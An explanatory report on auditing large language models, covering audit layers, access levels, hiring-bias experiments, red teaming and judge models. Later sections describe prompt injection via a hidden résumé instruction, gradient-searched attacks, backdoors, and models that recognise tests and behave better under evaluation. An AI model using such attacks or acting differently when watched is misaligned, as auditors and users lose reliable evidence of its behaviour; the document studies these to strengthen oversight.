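# Auditing large language models: methods, regulators' capacity and sociotechnical investigation

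## What is an audit of a language model, and what does it cover?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains a neural network on a very large body of writing, adjusting the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the next words well. With further training, the same model can answer questions, write code or summarise job applications.

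An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, with evidence and a reported conclusion. It may cover the model, a product that contains the model, the company that trained it, or a procedure inside that company. The criteria may come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. The auditor gathers evidence from tests, documents, system logs and interviews. The auditee is the organisation whose system or conduct the auditor examines. The audience, which may be a regulator, a corporate customer, an insurer or the auditee's own board, relies on the conclusion without being able to repeat the work.

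Published definitions of an audit mostly agree, but they differ over the criteria. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic, independent process of collecting and weighing evidence about what an entity does or is, and reporting the results to the people concerned. This includes what the paper calls risk audits, which are open-ended inquiries into how a system might do harm, as well as compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the companies with the most capable models, uses a narrower definition, in which an audit assures others that an organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. The narrower definition is more useful to a reader who wants to know what a clean report means. A risk audit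 can still meet it if somebody states how much risk is too much, but without that threshold the work is research.

### Audits and their relatives

People use the word "audit" loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that it had come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) arranged related practices by how narrow the question is and how much control the organisation under examination keeps over the work.

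Exploratory work, at the broad end of the first scale, is an open search for harms that nobody has listed yet. Structured work goes through a fixed list, such as the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Focused work studies one harm, such as discrimination, from several sides. Specific work applies a single metric or requirement. An audit in the strict sense needs criteria, so it usually falls towards the narrow end. Narrow audits can also help get problems fixed. The Gender Shades study measured how often commercial face-analysis products got people's gender wrong, broken down by gender and skin tone, and its researchers credit the focus on that one metric with getting three vendors to shrink the gaps. But an auditor who uses only one metric will miss whatever it doesn't measure, so Bogen advises pairing narrow tests with broader inquiry.

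People confuse several other practices with audits. An evaluation measures what a model or system does, for example the share of medical questions it answers correctly. Its score can be evidence in an audit, but is not a judgement on its own. Bogen wants evaluators to set the threshold of concern before they run a test, because afterwards they can too easily explain away a bad result. METR, a research organisation that has run evaluations with leading AI companies, has warned outsiders not to mistake that work for meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish verification, which checks one particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model.

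Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and it can serve quite different purposes. OpenAI told the red-teamers of its GPT-4o model to look for new risks as well as to stress its safeguards. A public exercise at the DEFCON hacker conference sorted the attacks into 21 categories the organisers had set beforehand. A company that reports only that it "red-teamed" a model has not disclosed what the exercise covered or how independent it was.

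An impact assessment describes whom a system may affect and how. The organisation that builds or uses the system often writes it, and an auditor may later check whether the organisation did so properly. Certification goes further than an audit because, as Mökander and colleagues point out, it requires predefined standards and institutions that protect the integrity of the process, neither of which an audit report provides by itself. An investigation usually starts from an event or a suspicion, and the investigator looks for an explanation, with or without a standard to judge by. A sociotechnical investigation covers the system in use, including its users, the organisation around it and the people it affects.

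Bogen's second scale concerns independence. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself, often through an internal team that reports to the board. A second-party auditor works under contract to the company. A third-party auditor is independent of both the company and its business partners. Auditors closer to the company see more but have less freedom to publish.

Audit contracts vary widely, as two reviews of hiring software show. HireVue, which sold assessments that scored video interviews, hired the audit firm ORCAA and then required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. The report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced the wording of the findings. The hiring company pymetrics paid academics through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results, under a contract that barred pymetrics from editing the findings. The academics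 published the contract and their test protocol, but other scholars still saw a conflict of interest.

The terms "second-party" and "third-party" are not used consistently. Bogen notes that people often class any auditor with a financial tie to the auditee as second-party. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, to include independent auditors whom the auditee may well pay, though they want the field to look urgently for other ways to pay auditors. A reader who sees "third-party audit" on a company's website should find out who paid for the audit and who could have blocked its publication.

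### Where the practice comes from

Audits of language models come from two separate traditions. The older is financial auditing, in which an accountant enters a company by agreement, reads its books and signs an opinion that investors rely on. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) borrow from the accounting scholar Michael Power the idea that an audit is "an active process of making things auditable". An accountant can check a firm because the firm has kept its records in a form that the profession agreed on long ago. AI developers often document their work patchily, and Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the records, logs and design features that an outsider needs to check a system. Mökander and colleagues also trace this professional tradition to software testing in computer science and the certification of consumer goods before sale.

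The other tradition began with activists. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic organisations worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that no civil rights statute yet forbade. In the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers looked for homes so that researchers could compare how landlords and agents treated Black and white applicants. Even carefully matched testers differ in ways that nobody can measure, so researchers moved towards correspondence experiments, in which they send employers fictional applications that differ in one attribute, such as the name. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) describes these experiments as a classic form of audit study. In the best-known case, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements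 with four résumés each, and applicants whose names suggested they were Black heard back less often.

In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues applied the method to online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*, the paper that Mökander and colleagues credit with starting the field. Platform auditors write programs that pose as users, called sock puppets, or recruit volunteers who share what a site has shown them. The news outlet The Markup recruited a panel of people who installed a special browser that recorded data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. The method suits software well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor can easily query an AI system again and again, which nobody can do with a human recruiter.

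An accountant needs the auditee's cooperation and aims to give assurance, whereas a tester needs the auditee not to know about the test and aims to expose harm. Mökander and colleagues favor cooperation, arguing that only the provider has much of the necessary knowledge. But they also insist on external auditors because they doubt that a company under competitive pressure can judge itself. They acknowledge but do not solve the problem of how an auditor can be both the provider's partner and its independent judge.

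### What language models change

Both traditions assume that a system has a known purpose. An auditor of software that detects fractures in X-rays knows what the software is for and can count its errors. The provider of a language model, meaning the company that trains it and offers it to others, cannot list in advance everything customers will use it for. Rules for one sector therefore cover only part of the risk, and good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another.

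One company trains a language model, another adapts it into a product, and a third, the deployer, uses that product in its own work. When harm follows, each can blame the others, and Mökander and colleagues regarded the division of responsibility between them as unresolved. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model.

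The system being audited can also change. Most customers use a model through an online service, and the provider can swap in a new version, rewrite its standing instructions or add a filter without changing the product's name. Users change their habits too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Mökander and colleagues had already concluded that a single check before launch was not enough and that auditors must keep monitoring the model afterwards.

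### The kinds of access

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on what the auditee lets them see, so readers of an audit need terms for describing access. The usual terms come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added a category for access to information beyond the model itself.

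| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Run test questions, try attacks by hand, carry out correspondence experiments |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Aim attacks with the help of that information |
| White-box | The weights, the internal activations (the numbers that arise inside the network as it processes an input) and the ability to train the model further | Study internal mechanisms, bring out abilities that lie dormant |
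| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, logs, internal test results, staff | Review methods and data, choose better tests |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds, so an auditor may read a company's internal test results without access to the model. Casper and colleagues call it de facto white-box access when an auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy the weights.

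Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" differently, to mean the fullest access of every kind, including access to premises, paperwork and personnel. Much of this is outside-the-box access in the table's terms. The sources also differ in emphasis. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields direct evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box testing is useful, but argue that rare failures and flaws in the training data are hard to find that way.

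### Three layers

To address the wide range of uses and the chain of firms involved, Mökander and colleagues split the audit into three parts that each examine something different, and connected the parts in a loop. They based this design on a review of 126 documents on existing procedures and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. They do not report testing the design.

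**Governance audits** assess the provider as an organisation. The auditor has at least three tasks. The auditor judges whether the company's management and quality controls can catch the risks specific to language models, creates an audit trail, and maps who is responsible for what, so that someone is accountable for each failure. The audit trail is a dated record of the model's intended uses, data, design choices and testing. These tasks require access to the provider's documents, premises and staff. The full report goes to the provider's directors and normally stays confidential, while selected evidence goes to the authorities and to firms that build on the model. Mökander and colleagues expect these audits to help most against malicious use, through licence terms and controls on who gets the model, and against leaks of personal data, through scrutiny of how the provider collected and handled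 its training text.

**Model audits** come after the initial training and before release. Since the model has no fixed purpose yet, the auditor has to choose which properties to examine, and Mökander and colleagues offer three conditions: the property should bear on a known social or ethical risk, it should carry over predictably into products, and existing tools should be able to measure it. They give four examples:

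- performance across many tasks
- robustness, or how the model copes with unexpected input
- information security, meaning how hard it is to extract training data from the model
- truthfulness

One suggested test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas. It yields a percentage score, but a high score does not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. The auditor can inspect the training data, or run the model through many plausible uses and combine the results. Either way, the auditor needs access to the model's parameters and training data, but not to the rest of the company. The findings go to the provider, who may redesign the model, and to product builders, for example in a model card, a short description of the model's properties and limits.

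**Application audits** assess products and have two components. In a functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the provider intended for the model. In an impact audit, the auditor examines how the outputs affect different groups of people and the environment, regardless of the stated purpose, both before launch and continuously afterwards. Auditors usually need only black-box access and public information. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for every provider but use application audits selectively, with at least a summary of each result made public.

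The connections between the layers matter as much as the layers themselves. An application auditor checks whether the product's builder has respected the limitations that the model auditor listed. The provider uses logs from products in use for its next redesign, and the governance auditor checks that it has a procedure for acting on them. Different organisations can do the different parts, which helps because an expert in corporate governance is seldom also an expert in neural networks or employment law.

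### A hiring tool, layer by layer

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and rents a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool sends each application to a provider's language model and asks it to score the applicant from 0 to 100, then forwards the applications that score above a cut-off to a recruiter. The provider, the vendor and the employer are separate companies.

The governance auditor visits the provider to check whether the licence terms allow hiring decisions, and on what conditions. The auditor also asks which employee has to act if a vendor reports that scores differ between men and women, and whether anyone warns customers before a new version of the model replaces the old one. The vendor should learn from this layer which uses the provider permits and what testing the model has undergone.

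A model auditor has only the model and its training data, without a vacancy or applicants, but can still run some relevant tests. The auditor can give the model the same career history in several layouts and see whether its assessment changes, or hide a line in a résumé that instructs the model to award full marks. Asking for summaries of long documents may show whether the model adds qualifications that people never claimed. The auditor can also look for stereotypes about occupations in the training text. Mökander and colleagues concede that the auditor can say little about unjust discrimination, because its meaning depends on context and varies between jurisdictions. If the tests show that layout affects the scores, the auditor includes that finding in the report on the model's limitations.

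The application auditor then checks the tool's functionality and impact. The functionality check covers whether automated scoring is lawful where the employer recruits, whether the provider's licence permits it, and whether the vendor has fixed the layout problem, perhaps by converting every application to one template. To check impact, the auditor can test the tool with pairs of applications that differ only in the name, a method called a correspondence experiment. The auditor can also measure real outcomes. If 600 men and 400 women applied, and the tool forwarded 180 men and 80 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of about 0.67. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent auditors to calculate this ratio for automated hiring tools, and a ratio below 0.8 generally suggests disparate impact under American tests.

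The two results may differ. If the model marks down gaps in employment, and more of the women have such gaps, swapping names won't change the model's output, but the ratio will still be 0.67. An auditor who ran only the name test would report that the tool is fair. To find the cause, somebody has to trace the effect back from the tool to the model. The vendor examines its instruction to the model, the provider receives the logs, and the next auditor of the model knows to test for employment gaps.

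Even a good application audit can miss how the employer uses the tool. For example, the employer may set a cut-off of 70 when the vendor recommends 50. Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over such a setting in Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon objected that the testers had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99%, and the ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80%. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that auditors should test actual conditions of use, which seems right, since applicants are affected by the setting the employer chose.

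Recruiters make further decisions after the screening stage. Vecchione and colleagues say a résumé test shows a "thin slice" of hiring. They cite an analysis of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of the studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and these showed substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. A hiring process could therefore end in unequal offers even if its screening tool had an impact ratio of 1.0.

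### What the three layers leave open

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that their model audit depends on measures of robustness or truthfulness that actually capture those ideas, a requirement social scientists call construct validity. Philosophers disagree about what truth is, and different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. Mökander and colleagues settle for workable definitions, much as courts do, and accept that a measure becomes less useful once companies aim for it.

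Mökander and colleagues also leave open who should do the auditing, listing five candidates: private firms paid by the provider, a government agency, an industry body, nonprofit organisations, and an international organisation. Private firms may innovate faster but have reason to please their clients, while an agency could be more independent and uniform but slower. Audits cannot address some harms. If translators and copywriters lose work to capable models, the models have not malfunctioned, and the remedy is political. Mökander and colleagues add that their scheme suits a world with few providers, and would work less well if many organisations could train such models or if every user had a personal version.

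Brundage and colleagues identify another gap. The model audit of 2023 takes place before release, but a company may use a powerful model internally for a long time before releasing it, or never release it. They argue that harm can arise during that period too, and they want auditors to examine internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when auditors test one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation.

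Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for the downstream companies that build on these models, but decided against them because the companies are too many and too scattered to audit easily. In the hiring example, therefore, no audit layer requires anyone to examine how the employer trains its recruiters, who may overrule a score, or what a rejected applicant can do about it.

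## How do auditors test what a model does?

Much of the direct evidence in an audit comes from behavioural tests, in which the auditor gives the system inputs and judges the outputs. Most of these tests require only black-box access. The hard part is turning a phrase such as "treats applicants equally" into a number, because two competent auditors can do it differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

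### From a criterion to a number

The auditor starts by defining what to measure. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using language models as evaluators, borrows a scheme for doing this from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. A broad idea such as fairness has many meanings, so the auditor picks one, defines it, and chooses an indicator that gives each case a score. For a tool that screens job applications, the definition might be that an applicant's apparent race has no effect on the result. The indicator is then the tool's decision on applications that are identical except for the name. Another auditor might define fairness as passing similar shares of Black and white applicants, which requires a different test. The measurement is valid if the scores can support a conclusion about fairness as the auditor defined it.

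The auditor also decides whether to test the model alone or the whole product, with its standing instructions, filters, databases and saved preferences. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employer's mental health chatbot. A worker types that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines. An outside service then classifies the case as a crisis, the model writes a therapeutic reply, and the worker's momentary stress leads to a formal report. Each component could pass its own test, and a test of the whole product would reveal the problem but not its source. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to test the model and also examine how the parts interact.

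The auditor then chooses the inputs. A random sample of real inputs lets the auditor estimate how often a behavior occurs in use, while hand-picked inputs show only that it can occur. Invented inputs are less realistic, but the auditor can make them identical except for the detail being tested.

The same input can produce different outputs, because a language model normally chooses each next word partly at random. Auditors can turn this randomness off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes results easier to repeat but may misrepresent a product that runs at a higher setting. Otherwise they sample several outputs per input. With *n* inputs and *k* outputs for each, the squared standard error of the average score is

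σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nk*),

where σ_b² is the variance between inputs and σ_w² the variance between repeated outputs for one input. More repeats shrink only the second term. An auditor who runs 200 applications 50 times each has 10,000 outputs, but still knows about only 200 applications.

The auditor then scores the outputs, estimates the error and compares the result with a threshold, preferably one set before the test.

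### A correspondence experiment in numbers

Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 applications to a screening tool twice, once under name A and once under name B. The names suggest different racial groups, and everything else is the same.

| | Passes under name B | Fails under name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes under name A** | 450 | 70 |
| **Fails under name A** | 30 | 450 |

The pass rates are 52% for name A and 48% for name B. An auditor who treats these as two independent samples of 1,000 calculates a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2/1,000), or about 0.022. Dividing the gap of 0.04 by this standard error gives a *z* of about 1.8. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if *z* exceeds 1.96, which happens by chance only about 5% of the time, so this auditor reports no significant difference.

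That calculation ignores the pairing. Applications differ mostly in their qualifications, and each pair holds those constant. The 900 pairs with the same result under both names carry no information about which name does better. If the name had no effect, the other 100 would split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

*z* = (70 − 30)/√(70 + 30) = 4.0

Chance would produce a split this uneven in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments. A common correction for small samples, which subtracts 1 from the difference, gives 3.9. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2 to 6 percentage points.

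Some of the 100 decisions may have changed only because the tool's output is partly random. Random changes go in both directions equally often, so they cannot explain a split of 70 to 30. But to learn how many decisions depended on the name, the auditor would also have to submit each application twice without changing it and count how often the decision changes.

The tool therefore fails a rule that names must not affect decisions, but it passes the four-fifths rule, the American threshold of 0.8 for the impact ratio, because 48/52 is 0.92. Testing 10,000 pairs with the same proportions would raise *z* to 12.6 and leave the ratio at 0.92, so the tool would still fail the first rule and pass the second. The *z* value indicates how sure the auditor can be that names have an effect, and the ratio measures the size of that effect. How large an effect is acceptable depends only on the criterion.

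The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, and in June the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the interpretive parts. In its agenda, the commission projected that it would take final action in November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027, though the National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet appeared. Auditors who use the 0.8 threshold should therefore explain why.

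### What audits of hiring have found

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs, which they obtained from a large Texas school district through a public records request. For each of 801 applicants, they gave a model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the recorded interview, and asked it for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

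The auditors first compared how often OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would have selected the real applicants in each group. With a cut-off of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants passed more often, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications, so this comparison could not show whether the model was biased.

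In a correspondence experiment, Gaebler and colleagues changed the names, titles and pronouns in each application to make eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. To check that the changes worked, they had the models state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Across eight models, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than white applicants.

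A tool that deletes names before scoring would automatically pass a test that changes only the names. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity, the selection ratios changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked each of 14 models to make yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants to real job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, approved only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every later model had either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names.

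Each job posting appeared in four pairs, so the pairs were not fully independent. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole postings when they estimated the error. They also checked for false alarms by dividing the 5% significance level by 14, because 14 independent tests at the 5% level have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. At the stricter level, two of the smaller racial gaps, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were no longer statistically significant.

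Their data also show that significance tests and the four-fifths rule can give very different results. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so its racial gap implies a ratio of about 0.98 between the groups' approval rates, which passes the rule. Claude 3 Haiku approved only about 25%, and its gap of 5.80 points in favour of women implies a ratio of about 0.79, which fails.

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal of bias between generations of models. But their study includes only one model from the older generation, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that a version of GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants for teaching jobs. The task, the prompt or the exact version may matter as much as the generation.

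An audit's result can also depend on which output it measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of six racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Gao and colleagues also tested one of these models, GPT-4o-mini, and found that it approved women more often than men, by 1.85 points. As a recruiter in the study by Keita and colleagues, the same model estimated $899 more for the male version of the same résumé.

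Part of the salary gap comes from descriptive phrases that also differed between the male and female versions. One pair called the man a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager". Keita and colleagues reran 300 résumés with the same phrases for both genders. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role.

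The way an auditor signals identity can change the conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Asking whether a model is biased in hiring generally is therefore of little use. Gaebler and colleagues recommend auditing each application of a model separately, by testing the decision the product makes on applicants like those it will receive.

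### Testing against an adversary

Random sampling suits failures that ordinary users would meet, but it is poor at finding failures that someone is trying to cause, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. If an auditor tests *n* random inputs and sees no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. With 1,000 inputs, the true rate is therefore probably below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 failures a day for a product that handles a million daily requests.

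In red teaming, auditors choose a forbidden result, such as the release of another applicant's data, and try to cause it. They may rephrase a request, spread it over several turns of conversation, or hide instructions in a document the model will read. They may also have a second model write and refine thousands of attacks.

One successful attack proves that the failure is possible. To show how serious the failure is, the auditor also has to report how much effort the attack took, because a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

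A failed search is harder to interpret, because it shows only that these testers, with their skills, access and time, did not find a way past the safeguards. A useful report should therefore state the number of attempts, the methods, the testers' expertise and whether the product's filters were on.

### Scoring with another model

Auditors can record a model's yes-or-no decisions directly, but they have to interpret free text. Human graders are slow and expensive, so auditors often have a second language model do the grading, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives the output and a description of what to look for, and returns a score or a verdict.

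Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose 2% of a product's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of all answers, more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of the flagged answers will be harmful. The auditor can correct for this by having people grade a random sample, which gives estimates of the judge's two error rates:

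true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the sample as in the full test. If the judge is less accurate on some dialects or topics, auditors need to check it separately on each one.

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that people usually validate an LLM judge by checking its agreement with a reference such as human ratings, which covers only one aspect of validity. Safety tests often reduce complicated ideas of harm to a choice between harmful and harmless. Automated moderation tools have shown biases against Black and queer online communities. Human ratings have problems too. In one study the paper cites, annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who did not. The paper's guide has 45 questions for evaluators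 to answer in writing, including which model version and prompt the judge used, whether the trial set contained hard cases, and what harm a wrong score could do.

### Agents that act over many steps

Many language models now work as agents. They use software tools and select each action based on earlier results, sometimes over hundreds of steps. To test an agent, the auditor builds a simulated workplace with a task, tools and rules, then runs the agent through the whole task many times.

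An agent can break a rule and still complete its task, so the auditor has to read the log as well as check the final result. Agents are also harder to test thoroughly than chatbots. An agent may choose its tools while it runs, as Neumann and Singh note, so each run can take a different path through the system.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) examined whether language models can spot violations in such logs, and proposed splitting the work between a labelling model and an ordinary program. The model reads each step and marks which facts on a list are true, for example "payment confirmed" or "product shipped". The program then checks these labels against a rule written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

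After every step, the program rewrites the rule as whatever still has to be satisfied. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from shipping a product until payment is confirmed. The ban stays in force until the label "payment confirmed" appears. If "product shipped" appears first, the program reports a violation and the step at which it happened. If the labels are correct, any violation it reports did occur.

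The program can also return "undecided". For example, no log can show a violation of the rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid, because payment might still come after the log ends. An auditor needs to add a deadline to make the rule testable.

Alamdari and colleagues compared the methods in three simulated settings, in which agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or took a measurement with a thermometer. Several agents received the rules and produced the logs. Some judge models then checked the logs for violations, given the rules in plain English, with or without worked examples. Others also received a correct list of the facts at every step. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are correct with the share of actual violations that the method finds.

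Across 40 runs per method, the rule-tracking program scored highest, and it beat the largest models used as judges even when a small model did its labelling. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, so their main weakness seems to have been tracking order and timing. Labelling was easier, and even the smallest labelling model, Qwen-7B, was right 77% of the time in the truck setting, 87% in the kitchen and 98% in the science task. The much larger GPT-4.1 was right 78%, 99% and 98% of the time, respectively.

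A separate experiment used artificial logs in which one event had to follow another, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail at gaps of about 10 steps and dropped to nearly random guessing as the gap grew. The leading models handled this simple rule well but did worse when the rule had many branches.

The comparison somewhat favours the program, because Alamdari and colleagues defined the correct answers by running the same program with perfect labels. The scores therefore do not measure whether the formal rule captures the meaning of the English original, and in two of the settings the researchers translated the rules by hand. The judges in the main comparison were also models of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 generation, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Still, where order and timing matter, it makes sense to leave the tracking to a program that makes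 no mistakes given correct labels. For a rule such as "greet the customer warmly", the difficult part is assigning the label, which the program cannot help with.

### When a precise test measures the wrong thing

A very large sample does not help if the test measures something other than what its name suggests. This is a common problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method. Keita and colleagues cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology that found vague motivations for measuring bias. They also cite a study in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in advice on salary negotiation. Auditors can guard against this problem by first writing down what the test should measure, then checking the items against that definition and comparing scores with separate evidence from the task itself, such as errors in real use.

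Results also depend on how the auditor words the prompt. In another study that Keita and colleagues describe, acceptance rates in hiring emails shifted across 820 templates. Auditors usually deal with this by repeating the test with several wordings and reporting the range. Gaebler and colleagues produced four variants of their prompt by having a model translate it into a foreign language and back. They also left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, and added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance. The pattern held each time, though they ran these checks on only one model.

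Rewording test prompts may not be enough if every version is unrealistically simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), as summarised by Keita and colleagues, found that short instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic hiring context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. An auditor should therefore test a product with its real instructions.

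A model may also have seen the test before. Developers gather training text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are public, so a high score may reflect memorization. Auditors write new items after the model's training cutoff, keep items private, or change the names and numbers in old items to see whether the score falls. Outsiders cannot check the quality of private items.

Correspondence experiments can have this problem too. Gao and colleagues took their names from lists in two well-known discrimination studies, one published in 2004. A model trained on that literature could associate the names with tests of bias. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group, which makes any one name less likely to reveal the test.

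The hardest problem is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that some models write, in their reasoning before answering, that a scenario looks like an evaluation. In some experiments, models behaved better when their reasoning contained such remarks. A clean result may therefore show only how a model behaves when tested, and repeating the same test will not reveal the difference. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

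Artificial details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Keita and colleagues used 2,484 résumés, and all but one had the placeholder "Company Name" in place of employers' names. This kept employers' reputations from influencing the results, but it also made the résumés unlike real applications. Auditors try to make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use. They can also mix real and test conversations, ask the model to estimate which are tests, and measure how often it is right. If it can tell them apart, they can compare how it behaves in the conversations it identifies as tests with how it behaves in the rest.

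With white-box access, an auditor can look in the model's internal activations for signs that it recognizes a test. This may also help against audit manipulation, in which the company makes the system behave better under test. An auditor with only black-box access has to rely more on realistic tests and on records of what the system did outside tests.

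## How much access, data and computing power does an auditor need?

Auditors usually want more access to a system than its provider wants to give. Providers cite trade secrets, privacy and the security risk that anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for keeping some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, like details of training. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about evaluators on their premises taking secrets to rivals. Black-box access carries risks too. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data from models and to build imitations of them.

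Evaluators argue that testing the finished product comes too late and shows too little. Like Brundage and colleagues, the evaluation company Apollo Research is concerned about models that developers use internally before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo was preparing to place evaluators inside AI companies, so it has a stake in the answer.

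### The case against black-box access

Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in 2024, and some of their reasons hold up better than others.

Without further assumptions, no finite set of queries can rule out rare failures, such as those caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. White-box access cannot yet rule them out either, because researchers have fully explained how networks work only for simple tasks.

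White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor who has the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the model would move its output towards a failure, and use it to choose the next attack. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would never try. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box searches on open models. Auditors of a closed model can therefore use such attacks without seeing its weights.

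A black-box auditor also cannot tell whether a model is safe or a filter is blocking its harmful answers. That is a good reason to let auditors query the model and the filter separately, which does not require access to the weights.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box explanations are unreliable. A model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant may not match the process that produced the decision. A correspondence experiment partly avoids this problem because it can establish that a name changed the decision without asking the model why, although it cannot show how the name had that effect. They also complain that black-box tests give little help with repairs, but this matters less to an auditor who only has to judge whether a system meets a standard.

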